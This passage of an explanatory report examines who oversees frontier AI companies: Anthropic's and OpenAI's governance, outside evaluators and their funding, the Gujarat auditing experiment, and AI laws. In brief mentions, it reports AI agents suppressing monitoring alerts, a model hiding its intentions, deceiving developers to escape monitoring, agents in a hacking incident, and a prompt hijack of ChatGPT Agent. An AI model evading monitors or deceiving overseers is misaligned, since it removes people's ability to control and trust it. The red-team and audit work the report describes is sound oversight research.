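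The seven co-founders control most other shareholder decisions through one special share they hold together, which carries 50.1 per cent of the general vote and also lets them elect the other three directors. They decide by majority how to use it, so any four of them can control the vote, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out.

Unlike the trustees, the founders stand to gain a great deal from a high share price. Each has about 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If delaying a model cut the share price by 1 per cent, Amodei would lose about $200 million on paper. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* says the leaders have pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity, which would reduce his personal loss to about $40 million. The pledge doesn't remove the conflict of interest,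 because a higher share price would also mean more money for the causes they want to fund.

Directors may have a financial stake in the company even if the trustees who choose them have none. The safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board has two members, Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report in The Standard, also says that Anthropic used an exemption from stock-exchange rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors. Financial Express reports a proposed $3 million purchase of Anthropic shares by Liddell. The purchase would be small beside a founder's holding, but it would give a member of the safety committee an interest that the trust was designed to keep out.

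Stockholders, who do profit, may also be able to overrule Anthropic's trust. Its designers gave a supermajority of stockholders power over it as a check, and made the required majority grow over time, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). An early critic argued in *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

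The prospectus has since clarified the arrangement but does not fully answer this objection. As Mowshowitz reads it, the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' support. Employees vote on such matters with a special class of shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. This is a sensible precaution because it gives the most weight to employees who have given up the most profit, but the founders' wealth still depends on the company. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks designed for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. If he is right, its members could be entirely independent and still miss a technical danger.

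### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

A dispute at OpenAI has already tested whether directors without shares can control a company whose staff have many. In November 2023, its nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all employees threatened to leave, when many were expecting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

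The staff may have backed Altman for reasons other than their shares, since many admired him and the board had barely explained itself. But the directors' formal power was of little use once employees and investors refused to accept their decision. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If that is true, the board also lacked the facts it needed to supervise him.

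OpenAI reorganised in October 2025 under an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the company's directors. The foundation's safety and security committee can require safeguards and halt a release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's own board. The committee's power is more direct than the Anthropic trust's, because it can halt a release without first replacing anyone.

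The agreement also requires the company's directors to put the mission ahead of shareholders' profits on matters of safety and security. Thompson's definition, by contrast, leaves open which interest comes first at ordinary companies. The agreement's requirement is hard to enforce, because a director who wants to release a model for the money can usually argue that the release also serves the mission.

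The foundation has a financial interest too. In 2025 it received about 26 per cent of OpenAI, a stake then worth about $130 billion, which it plans to spend on causes such as medical research. A delay that lowered OpenAI's value by 1 per cent would have cost the foundation $1.3 billion. Most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure began, so they would largely be checking their own decisions.

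The power to halt a release also does little to correct what OpenAI tells the public. The German wiki case involved no product launch, and the important decision was whether to tell the site's owners and the public. A safety committee could press executives to disclose such a case, but only if someone told the committee what the agents had done.

A stock-market listing could also put pressure on this structure. One expert told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change the agreement should the structure make it hard to list at a reasonable valuation. According to a legal paper described in the same article, Anthropic's model is preferable, but a supermajority of investors can terminate its trust. People with money at stake can therefore try to weaken the safeguards at both companies, though OpenAI would have to persuade public officials first.

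## Outside evaluators, auditors and the law

OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, but it can correct a misleading statement only if someone tells it that the statement is wrong. Outsiders could correct such statements themselves if they had access to the models, records and staff behind the company's claims, enough expertise to notice what is missing, freedom to publish, and an income that didn't depend on their verdict. They need both access and freedom to publish, because an expert without access has little evidence to report, and one who needs the company's permission to publish can't contradict it in public.

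Outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Expertise is also a problem because the science is young. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure test results apply much beyond the test setting.

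The amount of material is another obstacle, and it means that even a capable and honest evaluator can miss something serious. The researchers who reviewed the Hugging Face attack had to leave much of the reading to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, later wrote that the agents' analysis was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

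### METR: donors instead of clients

METR says it is funded mainly by donations, has accepted no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier companies' employees. METR's *Updates* records an August 2026 announcement of around $71 million in commitments from the previous six months. Barnes explains in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR needs a lot of money partly because it competes with AI companies for staff.

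The companies give METR "significant free tokens", meaning free use of their models. METR uses these for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so a company could make its work harder by withdrawing them. Donors who fear losing control of AI may be keener to support an evaluator that keeps finding danger, which would bias METR towards alarm. Its need for the companies' cooperation would have the opposite effect.

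METR has criticized a company that gives it access. In May 2026 it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with AI automating AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. The criticism evidently didn't stop Anthropic from working with METR, since it gave METR much deeper access five months later.

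METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to siloed within the organisation. The policy covers METR's relationships with AI companies as well as technical secrets. Companies would be unlikely to give METR access without such rules, but the rules also mean that if METR publishes nothing about a company, outsiders can't tell whether it found no problem, never looked, or promised not to say.

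In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. METR has done more since then, but a company that calls METR's work an "audit" may still be claiming more than METR would.

### Government institutes

Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute, so it loses no fees by criticising a company, but it depends on companies for access to their systems. When the British government set it up in 2023, ministers said it would not be a regulator and would not declare any system safe. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as voluntary. A company that disliked either body's reports could stop cooperating, and a government that hoped for AI investment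 might not object strongly.

The institutes have expertise. In 2025 CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's staff first thought an attacker couldn't exploit the flaws, but then combined them with a trick that hijacks the AI itself, and the attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

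OpenAI published this story itself. A company can fix a security flaw and take credit for inviting the people who found it. It has less reason to welcome a finding that a model hides its intentions in a way nobody knows how to fix, and voluntary agreements are least dependable for findings of that kind.

Evaluators also make mistakes, and they may prefer to play them down. One of the incidents OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 took place in testing that involved the British institute. When a test goes wrong, someone other than the evaluator should investigate.

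### Auditors whom the company pays

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) promises that no payment depends on the results. This rules out the most direct financial pressure, but an evaluator also wants the next contract. For example, an evaluator that makes $1 million a year from a client with a 90 per cent chance of renewing each year can expect nine more years of business. If a harsh report cuts the chance of the next renewal to 60 per cent, and later renewals stay as likely as before, the evaluator can expect only six. The report costs it $3 million in expected revenue, even though the client pays this year's fee in full.

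The same post includes excerpts from OpenAI's contracts. Assessors sign confidentiality agreements and need OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it has let several assessors publish detailed reports. But under the contract, the outputs of unreleased models are confidential, as is anything an assessor discovers by using them. If OpenAI shelved a model after a bad test, as it later did with GPT-6.1 Astra, an assessor under these terms would need OpenAI's permission to tell the public why.

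The contract's terms are also confidential, as were those of OpenAI's old exit agreements. OpenAI did at least publish excerpts, which let readers see the limits that some of its assessors work under.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator (an outsider who works inside the company) was Faculty, an AI company owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic funds the work directly. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture is too large to depend on one client's audit fee, but the partnership presumably earns more when businesses trust Claude. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess, a standard Accenture doesn't appear to meet.

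### Embedded evaluators: what the companies promised and delivered

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that embedded evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations that followed told Reuters, in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

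The fear of leaks is reasonable, since an evaluator may visit several rivals in a year. One remedy under discussion would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, but it would also make them more dependent on a single company's goodwill.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic said it could not veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material. On these terms, METR comes closer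 to passing all four tests than any other evaluator described here.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. The company is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in that tier while it reviews a chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. An evaluator that needs approval to publish could meet this rule and still be unable to contradict Anthropic publicly.

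METR has since published two reviews of that August report, on 20 October and 5 November. On 22 October it also published a study of OpenAI's internal monitoring, for which one employee each from METR and Redwood spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that watches OpenAI's agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI's tolerance of that publication suggests that it wants more than praise from outside evaluators.

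OpenAI's own programme followed on 16 November, with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a fairly narrow task. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR had proposed. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

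Apollo, which will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, has published the most informative terms. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can report any refusal by OpenAI to confirm a statement, so readers will at least know there was a question OpenAI declined to answer.

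Critics replied that none of this amounted to employee-like access. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before speaking substantively with any employee who isn't on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the Nightingale research group, objected that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

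In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) praises the choice of assessors but finds that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This gap matters because the German wiki and Medicare cases raised questions that model tests can't answer about what OpenAI's managers knew and when they told people.

OpenAI's treatment of its staff may also affect what assessors hear. In autumn 2026 it fired three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right, but Balesni wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. If they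 are, assessors will learn less from interviews, even those with people on the approved list.

### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid

It is hard to know how much the choice of payer affects an AI audit, because nobody has compared the same evaluators under different payment arrangements. Researchers have made this comparison for pollution audits. The Indian state of Gujarat required many factories to have private auditors measure their emissions, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories.

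About half the factories kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians then repeated some of the readings at the same factories, without telling the auditors in advance which ones they would repeat. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings proved accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), while repeat readings showed the true share was 59 per cent. Many of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters.

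Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully only where the new rules applied. The old reports were therefore false because of the incentives, not because the auditors were incompetent. But the researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of central payment.

| Feature of the Gujarat reform | AI auditing in November 2026 |
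|---|---|
| Auditors assigned at random | Companies choose their evaluators, or evaluators and companies agree to work together |
| Payment from a central fund | Donors pay METR and taxpayers pay the government institutes, but companies pay many others |
| Technicians repeat some readings | Evaluators at the same company mostly study different questions |
| Extra pay for accuracy | No comparable scheme |
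| A regulator receives the results | Evaluators report mainly to the company and, if the terms allow, the public |

Paying evaluators centrally would be easy to afford. A levy of 0.1 per cent on the annualised revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI would raise about $131 million a year, nearly twice what METR raised in its six months of fundraising. Assigning evaluators at random would be harder, because few organisations can do the work. A lottery among five evaluators would still stop a company from picking the most lenient one, though some of the five might have conflicts of interest.

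Repeat checks work well for smoke because a second technician can put a probe in the same chimney. An overall judgement such as "the risk is low" can't be measured again in this way, but many of the facts behind it can be rechecked. A second evaluator could search the same test runs for break-ins, or reread a sample of transcripts that the first evaluator had classed as harmless. An evaluator who knew this might happen would have a good reason to be careful.

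### What the laws compel

Nobody has to volunteer for an audit that the law requires. The table compares three laws that cover frontier developers.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Developers covered | Those that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations; the fullest duties need revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Those whose model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10^25 operations |
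| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

At its October revenue rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every six and a half minutes. The European fine could reach about $2.4 billion, as much as a year of the tax Amodei suggested in 2025. Only the European fine is large enough to weigh against the commercial reasons for silence, though the damage to a company's reputation from being found to have broken the law could hurt it more than any American fine.

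SB 53 comes closest to banning downplaying. It forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage it, but exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. An executive could break this law by publicly denying a danger she privately believes will lead to disaster, but probably not by expressing sincere optimism that seems reasonable, even though this may misinform the public just as badly.

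The law also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model. In the report they must summarise their assessment of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators took part, but they don't have to invite any. They can redact trade secrets and security details if they describe what kind of material they removed and keep the full version for five years. An investigator could then check whether a redaction protected the public or the company.

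SB 53 requires developers to report only some incidents. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could plausibly argue that the duty to report didn't cover the German wiki, and perhaps not the Hugging Face attack either. Developers report to California's Office of Emergency Services, which will publish anonymised summaries, but the owner of a hacked computer may still not be told.

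The RAISE Act has a shorter reporting deadline, 72 hours, and creates an office within New York's financial regulator to oversee developers. The 29 days OpenAI took to tell Australia about the Medicare incident would exceed that deadline, provided the incident was serious enough to fall under the law.

Illinois's SB 315 also requires annual audits, beginning in 2028. Unlike a duty to report incidents, an audit can find what a company never reported. But the Gujarat factories also had compulsory audits under the old system, and most violations went unreported. A state that lets each developer choose and pay its auditor should expect some of the same trouble. Annual audits may also be too infrequent, since Anthropic released several models within months of each other in 2026.

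Two California bills introduced in 2025 deal with auditors. AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would require AI auditors to register with the state and give people a way to report auditors' misconduct. SB 813, as first drafted, would have let the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits. Certifiers who compete for developers' business have a reason to be lenient, and the legal defence would have weakened the threat of damages.

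EU law goes further on access. The European Commission can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can fine a company that refuses access. This lets a public authority choose the evaluator, as Gujarat's reform did. Developers must also evaluate their most powerful models, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the law sets deadlines of two to 15 days for the first report of an incident, depending on the harm. The code also asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it doesn't define the term.

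### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on the day it named its four assessors, using consumer protection and public nuisance laws that long predate frontier AI. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that he accused the company of misleading consumers about its efforts to test its models safely, and called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". He wants a court to order safer testing and make OpenAI give up the profits from practices he considers dangerous.

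These are allegations, and OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. But if the case goes ahead, the state could demand internal emails and test records that no embedded evaluator has been promised. A court could then compare what OpenAI's managers knew with what they told the public, which most of the evidence about downplaying doesn't allow.

The suit may also make other companies less willing to disclose problems, because their lawyers will see that OpenAI's disclosures were used against it. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta cited several of these disclosures, including a report in early October that OpenAI's agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. A firm legal duty to report would reduce this problem, because companies would then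 face a penalty for staying silent.

### The White House Accord and the FTC

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence created no such duty. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX's AI business and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. They promised to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна notes in *Контроль замість безпеки* that the accord has no instructions on how to carry out the reviews. A signatory could hire a friendly consultant for two weeks, keep the report private and reasonably claim to have complied. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter asking for evaluators to have full independence, broad access to models and protection against retaliation.

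The accord had some effect, since OpenAI presented its November programme partly as a way of meeting its commitments under it. The accord may also gain a little legal force indirectly, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, can act against deceptive business practices and has often treated a broken public promise as deceptive.

The FTC has an inquiry under way. An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that it covered the whole industry, including Anthropic and OpenAI, and Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The inquiry doesn't mean the FTC has found wrongdoing. Some members of Congress have proposed a bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them for independent security audits.

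### No duty to forecast job losses

None of these laws specifically requires a developer to report how many jobs it expects its products to eliminate. SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers only catastrophic risk, which does not include job losses. A company could internally forecast ten million lost jobs, tell the public that it saw no cause for concern, and not violate that ban. The EU's definition of systemic risk mentions effects on "society as a whole", which a regulator might interpret broadly enough to include mass unemployment. But the code of practice singles out chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

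Existing rules on layoffs apply to employers. American companies with at least 100 workers must generally give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, and since 2025 New York's notice form has included a question about whether automation was a cause. Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley proposed a bill in November 2025 that would make large employers report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. Once the EU's rules on high-risk AI take effect, employers will have to tell workers before using such systems on them. None of these measures would require AI developers to disclose their forecasts of job losses.

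Investors have slightly more protection than workers, because securities law can punish a company for misleading investors about a job-loss forecast that matters to its business. The FTC could obtain the forecasts directly, because it can order companies to file special reports on their business and practices without first accusing them of anything. It could ask each AI company for every internal estimate of job losses since 2023, with the date and the names of the recipients, and publish a summary that left out trade secrets.
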